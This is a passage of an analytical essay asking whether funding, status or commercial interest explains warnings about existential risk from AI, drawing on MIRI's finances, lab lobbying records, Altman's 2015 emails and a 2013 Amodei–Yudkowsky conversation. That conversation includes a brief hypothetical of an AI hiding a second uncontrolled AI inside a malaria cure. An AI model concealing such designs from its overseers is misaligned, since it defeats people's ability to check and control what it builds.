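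Larger donors arrived in 2006, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), for which a prospective donor went through the institute's tax forms. In 2007 three people gave $323,000 between them, including $125,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Emerson, the institute's director from 2004 to 2009, won Thiel's support and moved the institute to the San Francisco Bay Area. Bostrom's institute in Oxford opened in 2005 with a few academic posts, though it studied many dangers besides AI.

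Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, spent a few months in 2009 staying with people in the Bay Area who were worried about AI. There were about twenty of them locally, and many more people commented on their blogs. She wasn't convinced that AI was the most important thing to work on, and spent much of her stay arguing about it. In 2011 she began a doctorate in philosophy, hoping it would eventually qualify her for a job somewhere like Bostrom's institute. So by then a young person could plan a career around AI risk, though there were few possible employers. Grace has told this story to refute the idea that company heads invented the danger, so she had a reason to stress how early the concern began. But the tax forms also show that the organisation was very small.

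In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the institute's staff about their finances. According to Karnofsky (2011), the four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 a year, and Yudkowsky earned the most. Some of the research fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month, and others only room and board. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the preceding year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a new donor. The staff said that he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and hadn't found one.

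By 2015 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and other organisations had far more money to give away. That January Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. In the summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. This round of grants was worth more than four times what MIRI spent that year.

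The table combines these accounts with the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Spending by the Singularity Institute, later MIRI | Whom it paid | Main donors to work on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Unknown, but small | Yudkowsky | Brian Atkins |
| 2005 | About $72,000 on its programmes | Yudkowsky, mostly through grants | A few individuals |
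| 2010 | $645,000 | About four full-time employees, plus fellows | Thiel |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Staff with total pay of about $630,000 | Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | Staff with total pay of about $4.3 million | Open Philanthropy and many others |

### Could the money have come first?

Most of the fourteen early warners never earned a living from warnings. The main exceptions are Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell, who later ran or worked for institutes whose donors cared about this danger in particular. Russell founded his, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, in 2016, after his early warnings, when he already had a secure professorship. Bostrom published his list of existential risks three years before he had an institute. Nobody had yet been given an institute for studying human extinction, so although he might have foreseen that the subject would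 bring him one, he had little reason to count on it.

Yudkowsky depended on donors from the start, though he put their support at risk when he decided that he wasn't ready to build an AI. He also couldn't have foreseen where much of the later money would come from. Ten donors have given at least $500,000 each, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, and four of them are investors in cryptocurrencies or developers of them. Ethereum, the source of the largest gifts, didn't exist before 2015. (Evans, who sent the $7,000 in 2004, is also one of the ten. He later chaired the board without pay.)

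Some people nevertheless thought that Yudkowsky was making too much money from his warnings. In a comment on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same analysis of the tax forms, a critic complained that he asked others for sacrifices but lived in "relative luxury" at the institute's expense. The critic argued that if each dollar might save humanity, Yudkowsky should take a lower salary so that the institute could hire someone else. Yudkowsky had explained that he spent the money on healthy food and a large air-conditioned home for himself and his girlfriend in an expensive area, and that he wasn't saving for retirement. Another reader estimated that he took home about $50,000 a year after tax.

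The critic has a point about consistency, but it is weak evidence that the man being criticized didn't mean what he said. Plenty of people who sincerely believe that a small donation can save a child's life also live in comfortable homes. The sum is also too small to explain much. *SIAI—An Examination* suggests that he could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer, though that is a guess, since he had no degree and no record in the industry.

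Karnofsky's interview contains better evidence. He advised the staff to turn their supposed insights into speech-recognition or translation software, which would bring them profits and prestige and test whether the insights were any good. They answered that spreading general knowledge about how to build AI might be dangerous. They also said that they had no immediate plans for more funding, which would be a surprising thing to tell a charity evaluator if they wanted money. Their refusal to sell anything is weaker evidence, because people with nothing worth selling would also have had a reason to refuse.

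### How the field grew

Funding grew sharply after 2015. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about its research, and another $3.75 million the next year, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. By July 2022, its grants to MIRI totaled over $14.7 million. Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend MIRI in 2011, was by then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders.

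MIRI soon became a small part of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, reports that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, over 300 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in AI safety research, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so in this case the donor was funding criticism of a field it had helped to create.

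Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community came about. They published their study in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, which is the subject of Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began in 2022 by using the FTX Future Fund, which distributed the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, to find out who was working on AI safety. They describe these people as an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares both its values and its ways of producing knowledge, and examine four ways it formed and spread its ideas.

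The community recruits through web forums and career advice. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, argue about it online and then choose a job that the community considers useful. Members also forecast such things as when human-level AI will arrive, which gives other people a date or a percentage to quote instead of a vague worry. They write research papers and often post them on their own forums without peer review, so that others can build on them within days. They also hold prize competitions, which attract outsiders to the community's questions. In 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly raise or lower its estimates of the danger from AI.

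Ahmed, a critic of the movement, told Overthink that many researchers consider its work pseudoscientific and that institutions had fallen for hype. Whether or not she is right, the four practices help to explain why concern about AI risk persists and spreads. Someone whose friends, employer and reading all focus on AI risk will find it easy to go on worrying. A politician who wants to know about the danger will find think tanks, polls and experts to consult. But the study is about how the community develops and maintains itself, and most of what it describes came long after the first warnings. The forum LessWrong opened in 2009, eight years after *Creating Friendly AI*, and no career advice of this kind existed when Good proposed his association.

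### Buying opinions or hiring people who have them

The money behind the later warnings may only have selected people who were already worried. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 computer science students fear AI, but only five of these 200 say so in public because the rest have other work to do. If a foundation then pays for 100 jobs in AI safety and worried students take all of them, the number of people who give public warnings might rise from five to 100 without anyone having changed their mind. To an outsider, the result would look the same as if the foundation had paid people to change their opinions.

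Ahmed and her colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations, because they studied only people and projects that had received money. They would also have needed to study similar people who hadn't. MATS offers a good opportunity to do this, because the applicants it narrowly accepts and narrowly rejects probably have similar opinions at first. If paid work creates belief, the accepted applicants should be clearly more worried than the rejected ones five years later. Even then, the cause might be what they learned or the friends they made rather than the pay.

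Grace was persuaded well before she earned a salary from the work. She tried to contact Yudkowsky in 2008, argued with his circle in 2009 and worked for MIRI in 2013. But the people who persuaded her were also her hosts and friends, and those ties can bias judgement too. Donors nearly always have to believe a warning before they fund it, because they lose money by doing so instead of earning it. Tallinn looked for reasons not to believe the argument before he gave money. But a gift is a smaller sacrifice for a very rich person, and Thiel may have been as interested in the benefits the institute promised as in the dangers it feared.

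FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its Future Fund dissolved. There were more public warnings about AI in 2023 than in any previous year, but this doesn't show how losing funding affects warnings, because other funders remained and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy. Comparing the fund's grant recipients with those of foundations that kept operating would be more useful than counting warnings in general.

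MIRI's contributions have fallen in a similar way, but more slowly. ProPublica lists $25.8 million in 2021, $1.6 million in 2022 and under $600,000 in 2024. Yet the institute became more outspoken over these years, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It could do this because it still had $15 million at the end of 2024, enough to cover about three more years of similar losses.

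The same filings support the critics' case better than the 2011 salary did. Yudkowsky's pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $599,970 in 2024, slightly more than the institute received in donations that year. A salary of that size might discourage someone from announcing that the danger had passed. But it doesn't explain why he warned people in 2001, or why he was still doing so in 2004, when the bulletin carried a request for $10 a month.

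### The risk of looking foolish

Before 2015, the most likely response to a public warning from an AI researcher was ridicule. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to consider the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, none of whom is among the fourteen early warners. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA.

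In August 2009, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman, summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported that members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup recommended telling people outside the field how unlikely such radical outcomes were, and why scientists felt comfortable. But the members agreed that research into verifying how complex systems will behave was valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was.

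A profession that needs public support has an interest in calming the public, and Horvitz and Selman mention the growing attention that Kurzweil's predictions were getting. But the members also had an ordinary reason for doubt. They had watched AI for decades, and the report concedes that researchers openly called its progress somewhat disappointing. Researchers who know how long it takes to teach a robot a simple task, such as recognising a cup, find it hard to believe that robots are about to take over.

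Bart Selman's later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, help compare these explanations. Selman recalls that the panel had felt the warnings came from outside AI and were too alarmist, but that about five years later a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds. He says this was mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He also notes that Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale. Many researchers became more worried as this investment grew, whereas researchers who were mainly protecting their interests should have become more reassuring. However, this is Selman's account of his colleagues' reasons, not their own, and many of them stayed calm.

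In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had been a member of the panel and was then chief scientist at Baidu, compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the problem is too distant to work on, but people repeated the remark because it made the worriers sound silly.

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, entered the field around this time because deep learning was advancing quickly, and was already worried about where it might lead. He remembers colleagues dismissing *Superintelligence* as "philosophy" and Russell as a relic of an older kind of AI. By about 2016 they were more polite. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he said he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whom it is best not to encourage. Naomi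 Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics' attitude was like the suspicion one has of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute in 2011 that its publications didn't impress him much because they were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could end humanity, but he held back partly because famous experts, who ought to understand the subject better than he did, mostly ignored the arguments. Experts who kept quiet to protect their reputations would have made the subject look less respectable to everybody else and given other experts another reason to keep quiet.

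Technical papers on the danger remained scarce for years. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and suggested four reasons. The problem involves so many people, present and future, that it is hard for any one researcher to take on. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Much of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain. Finally, the idea first became popular through science fiction, and newspapers encouraged this association, which put some academics off.

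Of these, the association with science fiction is most clearly about reputation. The point about smaller problems matters because it means that publications are a poor guide to what researchers feared. Someone who privately worried about human extinction might have written a paper on the safety of household robots without mentioning anything larger.

Money may also keep people from speaking out. In the introduction to the *First Monday* issue, which Hendrix quotes, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications. They were writing in 2024 about criticism of the industry in general. Their argument would have applied less to an AI researcher in 1995, when the industry was small, than to one who hoped for a job at Google in 2014.

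### Fame and being proved right

Some people benefited from their warnings. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller with an endorsement from Bill Gates on the cover, and it made Bostrom one of the best-known living philosophers. But he had been writing about the subject for sixteen years by then, and Hawking and Musk were already very famous. Fame is more likely to have tempted people who warned after 2014, once they had seen Bostrom's success.

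Wanting the respect of a small group is a more plausible motive for the early years, since that respect doesn't require a budget or a publisher. In the 2004 bulletin, Emerson presented Yudkowsky to donors as a top authority on how to build a moral AI, a subject on which he had very few rivals. Yudkowsky was 24 and self-taught and had no prospect of such a position in a university, so the respect of a few dozen people on a mailing list may have mattered more to him than ridicule from professors.

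But in 2001 this audience consisted largely of people who wanted superhuman machines as soon as possible. Many didn't want to hear Yudkowsky's warnings, and he became less popular with some of them for giving them. Most of the people who admired him for his warnings came later, through the blog posts he wrote from 2006 to 2009. Status therefore explains why he continued better than it explains why he began. It may be the best available explanation of why some of his followers took up the cause, because agreeing with him was a way to be accepted by people they looked up to.

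The institute also wanted prestige, and its staff openly told Karnofsky that they were trying to publish in academic journals partly to improve their standing. People who sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster would need experts to listen to them, so this isn't evidence of vanity. Wanting prestige for its own sake looks much the same as wanting it for the cause, but one could look at what the staff did when prestige and the cause conflicted, as when they turned down Karnofsky's suggestion about software.

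People who have been ridiculed for years also have a lot to gain from being right. They may start to see each new chatbot incident as confirmation and find reasons to discount good news. This can't explain why someone gave a first warning, because the ridicule came afterwards. Those who laughed have a similar stake in being right. Ng and the members of the 2009 panel had their own predictions to defend, and Selman deserves some credit for reporting so plainly that the mood had changed.

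### Who could afford to speak

If fear of ridicule kept people quiet, the first to speak should have been outsiders, the very secure and the retired, who had the least to lose. At first sight, the people who gave early warnings fit this pattern well. Wiener and Weizenbaum were established professors. Vinge taught mathematics and wrote novels, so AI researchers had no say in his career. Joy and Musk were rich, and Hawking had retired from his chair at Cambridge in 2009. Yudkowsky had no career to damage, and Butler did not sign his name.

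Legg is the clearest exception. He discussed the dangers of AI in his doctoral thesis, which examiners had to approve, at a time when he needed a job in the field. Doing so caused him no obvious harm. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research, and two years later he co-founded DeepMind.

The pattern is also weaker than it looks. Only four of the fourteen clearly worked in AI after it had become a field of its own: Weizenbaum, Omohundro, Legg and Russell. Weizenbaum and Russell had tenure, while Omohundro had left academia and ran a small company. If a quarter of AI researchers have tenure, and tenure makes no difference to whether they speak out, four warners picked at random would still include at least two with tenure about 26% of the time. The historians who compiled such lists have also tended to notice eminent people, and a graduate student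 who gave a warning in 1998 may have gone unrecorded.

Outsiders might also have spoken first because they knew less. A physicist who has never tried to program a robot can easily imagine that intelligence is a single problem that somebody will soon solve. Telling whether ignorance or freedom made the difference requires knowing what insiders privately thought, and the evidence on that is mixed. The members of the 2009 panel remained sceptical after months of discussion, although they were speaking in front of colleagues. But the highly cited researchers whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed a few years later did not, on average, consider the risk of an existential catastrophe negligible. People who see such a risk and say nothing may fear for their reputations. They may also lack interest, as seemed true of the strangers Krueger met at conferences, who could have admitted to a worry in private.

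A proper test of whether fear for their careers kept researchers from giving warnings would follow individuals over time. It could take everyone who published at the main AI conferences between 1990 and 2015, record when they got tenure, changed jobs or retired, and search their talks and articles for warnings. If fear had kept them quiet, the warnings should become more frequent soon after tenure or retirement. Tenured professors also get more invitations to speak, so the study would have to compare how often they warned per talk. It would also need an anonymous survey to check whether junior researchers were as worried as senior ones. If they were equally worried but spoke up much less often, the most likely explanation would be that they feared for their careers.

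## Commercial advantage

By 2026, researchers who warned the public about AI had less ridicule to fear, but many people suspected a sales pitch. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, but didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

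Critics called it marketing anyway, and in October Alexander answered them. He isn't neutral, since he had helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI may kill everyone. But he usefully separates three accusations that critics tend to treat as one, though they differ in who would gain and what behaviour we should expect. He says all three are clearly false.

| Explanation | Who must gain | What companies should do if it is right |
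|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | Anyone selling AI, or shares in an AI company | Warn most when raising money, and use danger in their advertising |
| Distant danger distracts from present harm | Companies facing lawsuits or rules over what their products already do | Talk about extinction when a scandal breaks |
| Danger justifies rules that shut out rivals | Large companies that sell access to models they keep to themselves | Lobby for strict licences, especially for models that anyone can download |

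Alexander first argues, partly from the 2024 survey, that researchers without a stake in the companies are just as worried. This argument counts against all three explanations. But he overstates it by saying that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton had worked for Google for ten years.

### Danger as proof of power

Serazio argues that AI companies have spent enormous sums on a business that hasn't yet proved itself, so they need investors and customers to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Saying that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful, and presumably able to handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that stories of disaster bring press coverage and impress investors. The law professor Ryan Calo had made the argument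 in Undark in 2023, after company heads signed the statement on extinction. He thought such talk would make businesses and universities afraid of being left behind, and politicians afraid of losing to China.

A warning about AI claims both that the machines will be very powerful and that people may be unable to control them. Only the first claim obviously helps sales, and a company can make it without the second, for example by promising that AI will cure cancer. The commercial explanation is therefore incomplete unless mentioning the danger also helps the company. It may do so by making the company more credible. A salesman who admits that a car is so fast it scares him may be more convincing than one who only praises it, though only if the fault is one that buyers will accept.

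The companies' advertising gives this explanation little support. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Some of the advertisements he describes show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If talk of extinction sold AI to the public, companies would probably use it in their advertisements more often.

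Anthropic ran a commercial during a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026. According to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026), it began with a burning house. A voice asked who would hit the brakes if necessary, and the next shot showed hundreds of gravestones. The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions." Altman wrote that he had taken the commercial for satire.

Landymore reads the commercial, which doesn't boast about what Anthropic's models can do, as an attempt to persuade people that Anthropic are the good guys. This is a fourth commercial use of danger, and a more plausible one than the first. A careful company can win customers from a careless one only if the customers think there is something to be careful about, so Anthropic has a stronger motive to talk about danger than its competitors have. But if Anthropic is selling its carefulness, Hubinger's remark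 is hard to explain as marketing, because the company would hardly want a senior employee to announce that it has no plan.

Investors are a different audience for the warnings. When Serazio was writing, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The shares cost $83 in the offering and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. So ten weeks of headlines about extinction hadn't scared investors away, but this doesn't show that the headlines attracted them. Some of the largest buyers had other reasons to invest. Google put in about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both supply Anthropic with computing.

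The listing allows a better test, which is to compare Anthropic's share price with those of similar companies in the days after an employee says something alarming. If danger impresses investors, Anthropic's shares should do better, at least when the statement is about its own models. Ruling out chance would require many such statements.

Newport, a computer scientist who is sceptical of the warnings, quotes the Anthropic engineer Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The critics would predict this, because senior employees usually own more shares. But senior employees also tend to know more about the models, and the earliest of them chose to join a company whose founders were already worried, so the pattern doesn't help the critics' case.

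### Distraction from present harm

Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, argues that it suits company heads for regulators to worry about science fiction instead of the harm the companies' products do today. Marx's main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account because of violent conversations but hadn't told the police, and the killer kept planning the attack with ChatGPT from a second account. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over the shooting.

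Calo argued that campaigning against extinction costs less than fixing bias, errors and energy use, which takes staff and money. He expected the campaign to produce vague white papers, workshops and some donations to computer science laboratories. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that the threat of extinction misdirects the industry's opponents as well as its regulators.

This explanation works only if attention to extinction reduces attention to other harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, shows that it might not. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the harms of AI, 20 of them about extinction. If the total is fixed, 30 more articles about extinction reduce the number about other harms from 80 to 50. But if the alarm makes editors more interested in AI generally and the total rises to 160, the number about other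 harms rises to 110.

Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that, by several measures, attention to present-day harms rose clearly between that spring's open letters and the end of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety were more willing to support action on present harms. Neither result is conclusive. The rise in attention may have come from the spread of ChatGPT rather than the letters, and people who support a policy in an experiment may never vote for it. Häggström also acknowledges that his sympathies are mainly with AI safety. Still, these studies are better evidence than the critics offer for the opposite view.

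Even if the warnings did distract people, this would point to a commercial motive only if companies had intended it, and by 2026 it was a risky way to avoid regulation. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that after Coxon's post Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A company that issued warnings in the hope of escaping a fine over its chatbot would have brought on a threat to its whole business. Calo's expectation of white papers and workshops was reasonable in 2023 but is out of date. However, executives may have judged that such a bill would never pass.

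A direct test of whether executives talk about extinction to distract from AI's present harms would check whether they mention it more in the weeks after each lawsuit or scandal than in the weeks before. The early warnings don't need this test, because in 2001 there was hardly any AI industry and so very little harm to distract anyone from.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Safety laws can burden small competitors more than large companies. If obeying a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million.

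The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies this argument to Amodei. It gives the example of brand-name drug makers designing the approval process for generics so that no generic could ever afford to pass, and notes that restrictions on open-source models are the first pillar of his policy programme. Amodei answered the general charge in an exchange on X. He said that people face a false choice between regulating AI and concentrating it in a few hands, or leaving it alone and distributing it widely. He also said that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Some regulation does limit corporate power, but whether a given law does so depends on who has to obey it.

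The main American state bills mostly spared small companies. California's SB 1047, from 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its milder successor, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The start-up in the example would escape all of these. But a law like SB 1047 might have hurt Meta, a large rival that was giving its models away and couldn't easily control what other people did with them.

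If companies were warning about extinction to get such rules, they should have asked for them in private at least as eagerly as in public, but OpenAI did nearly the opposite. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. That same month, as Calo notes, he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if its rules were too burdensome, but he withdrew the threat within days. *Time* then published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI had argued to European officials drafting the AI Act that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Belshaw, in *AIs and alignment with human values*, reports the resulting complaint that OpenAI lobbied for less regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement.

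OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, saying that such rules should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta opposed it too, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous, although he had proposed something close to that requirement two years earlier. Later that year Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became a major donor to a political group that campaigned against the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

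Anthropic has acted more in line with its warnings, but not consistently. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, including removing the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. It then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. It did endorse SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI.

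OpenAI's lobbying is strong evidence against the theory that it wanted licences to keep out competitors. It also counts against the view that OpenAI's leaders act on their fears, because people who believe their product might kill everyone have good reason to accept strict rules. The record fits best with a company that wants to look responsible while giving up little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, that Amodei's proposals are too timid for someone who thinks the danger is extreme. The article warns that this mismatch makes it easy to dismiss him as another executive trying to shape regulation in his own favour.

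A worried executive could reply that a particular bill was badly written, or that it would give the lead to someone more reckless. This may be sincere, but an executive who isn't worried could say the same, so the reply is weak evidence of motive. A company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be stronger evidence. Amodei's call in 2026 for companies to coordinate and slow down is a weaker example than it first appears, because Anthropic was then one of the leaders, and leaders lose least when everyone slows down.

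Some critics are concerned only with the results of the warnings. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI development more secretive and concentrate it in fewer companies. This could be true even if everyone who gave a warning would regret that outcome.

### Amodei in 2013

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His main evidence for Amodei is a conversation about MIRI's strategy on 27 October 2013. MIRI (2014) lists the participants: Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser from the institute, Karnofsky, the Stanford graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Amodei, who was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics at Stanford and had no job in the technology industry.

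Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a 62-page edited transcript, and for most of it Amodei argues that the problem is easier than Yudkowsky thinks. Karnofsky opened by explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. Amodei said early on that he doubted whether an AI built from statistical methods that nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous, though that description comes close to fitting the models he now sells and warns about.

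Yudkowsky brought up his old example of a machine that covers everything with smiling faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine clever enough to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was aiming for.

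Amodei then suggested that many of the AIs that could end the world might fail first, because they would misunderstand something basic about how the world works. In that case, safety and competence would go together to some extent. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe.

Later they discussed an AI that designs a cure for malaria and hides a second, uncontrolled AI inside it under a harmless name. Amodei thought people could catch this by making the system print its plans and predictions. Yudkowsky doubted that governments could understand the danger. Amodei was more hopeful, pointing out that NASA takes asteroids seriously and that the Pentagon's research agency had once declined to fund some synthetic biology over safety concerns.

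He did agree with Yudkowsky that keeping a general AI within limits would be much harder than building a Mars rover, and that a machine could in principle care only about paperclips. The transcript shows that he took the subject seriously enough to discuss it for hours, years before he could profit from it. But these are not exactly the same warnings, and he gave hardly any.

The transcript slightly weakens Alexander's argument, because Amodei became more alarmed during the same years that he acquired a stake in the industry. AI also improved enormously in those years, which would explain the change equally well. By July 2017, Amodei was much closer to his present position. In a podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he worried that competition between laboratories would compromise safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. He was then an OpenAI employee and did not start Anthropic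 until four years later.

### Legg and Altman before their companies

Legg fits Alexander's claim better. He wrote near the end of his 2008 thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster. Three years later, when he was helping to run DeepMind, a LessWrong reader asked him how likely human extinction would be within a year of human-level AI. He answered that it might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Founding a company had not obviously changed how alarmed he was. He also didn't become a prominent public campaigner after Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and made him rich, though one might have expected him to if he had been using the danger to sell something.

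However, Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Institute's conference in 2010, and Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. A shared interest in superintelligence was therefore helping one company raise money five years before OpenAI existed. Legg could hardly have planned this when he wrote his thesis, but after 2010 someone who wanted to start an AI company had a reason to be known among people who worried about AI.

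On 25 February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post a few days later, he called for government regulation and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he had a general interest in the success of technology companies but no AI laboratory of his own.

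In the second post he wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". The first clear evidence that he was planning a laboratory is an email he sent three months later. With hindsight the remark sounds like an attempt to design rules for his own benefit, but that reading assumes he already had the plan when he wrote the post.

### The OpenAI emails and Brockman's diary

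An email that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its original mission. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a project that would hold the technology for the world through some kind of non-profit, while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. He also promised to support regulation. In June he sent Musk a longer plan that made safety "a first-class requirement".

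These messages express the same fear as the blog posts, though nobody was using them to sell anything to the public. They are still weaker evidence of Altman's beliefs than a diary would be, because he was trying to recruit Musk, a billionaire who had compared AI to nuclear weapons the previous summer, and had good reason to sound worried. Musk later alleged that Altman had echoed his fears to win his money and support. The trial might have tested this allegation, but the May 2026 verdict was based on Musk having sued too late. It left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission and whether Altman had meant what he wrote.

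The emails also suggest that fear of AI can be a reason to start an AI company, whereas critics assume that people who own AI companies talk about danger because it helps the companies. In May 2015 Altman used the danger to argue for starting one. If a terrible technology is coming whatever anyone does, it seems better that careful people should build it, and they need money to stay ahead. Anthropic's founders reasoned in much the same way when they left OpenAI. Karpf thinks that each of the company heads has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company getting there first. Somebody who believes this will both warn people and race, and need not be lying, although the belief is also a very comfortable one for an ambitious person.

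The court saw parts of Brockman's diary. In autumn 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing over whether to set up a profit-making company, he asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk, and worried that a promise to remain a non-profit might turn out to be a lie. He probably didn't expect anyone else to read the diary, which makes it the best private evidence in the case that one of OpenAI's founders cared about getting rich.

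Brockman's entries are limited evidence about why people gave warnings. He wrote them two years after OpenAI began, when the question was how to organise and fund it. They also show that he had scruples as well as a desire for money, and he wasn't the person at OpenAI who talked most about danger. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* article in which Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as an adviser on policy and ethics, recalls proposing in 2017 that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. According to Hedley, Brockman kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

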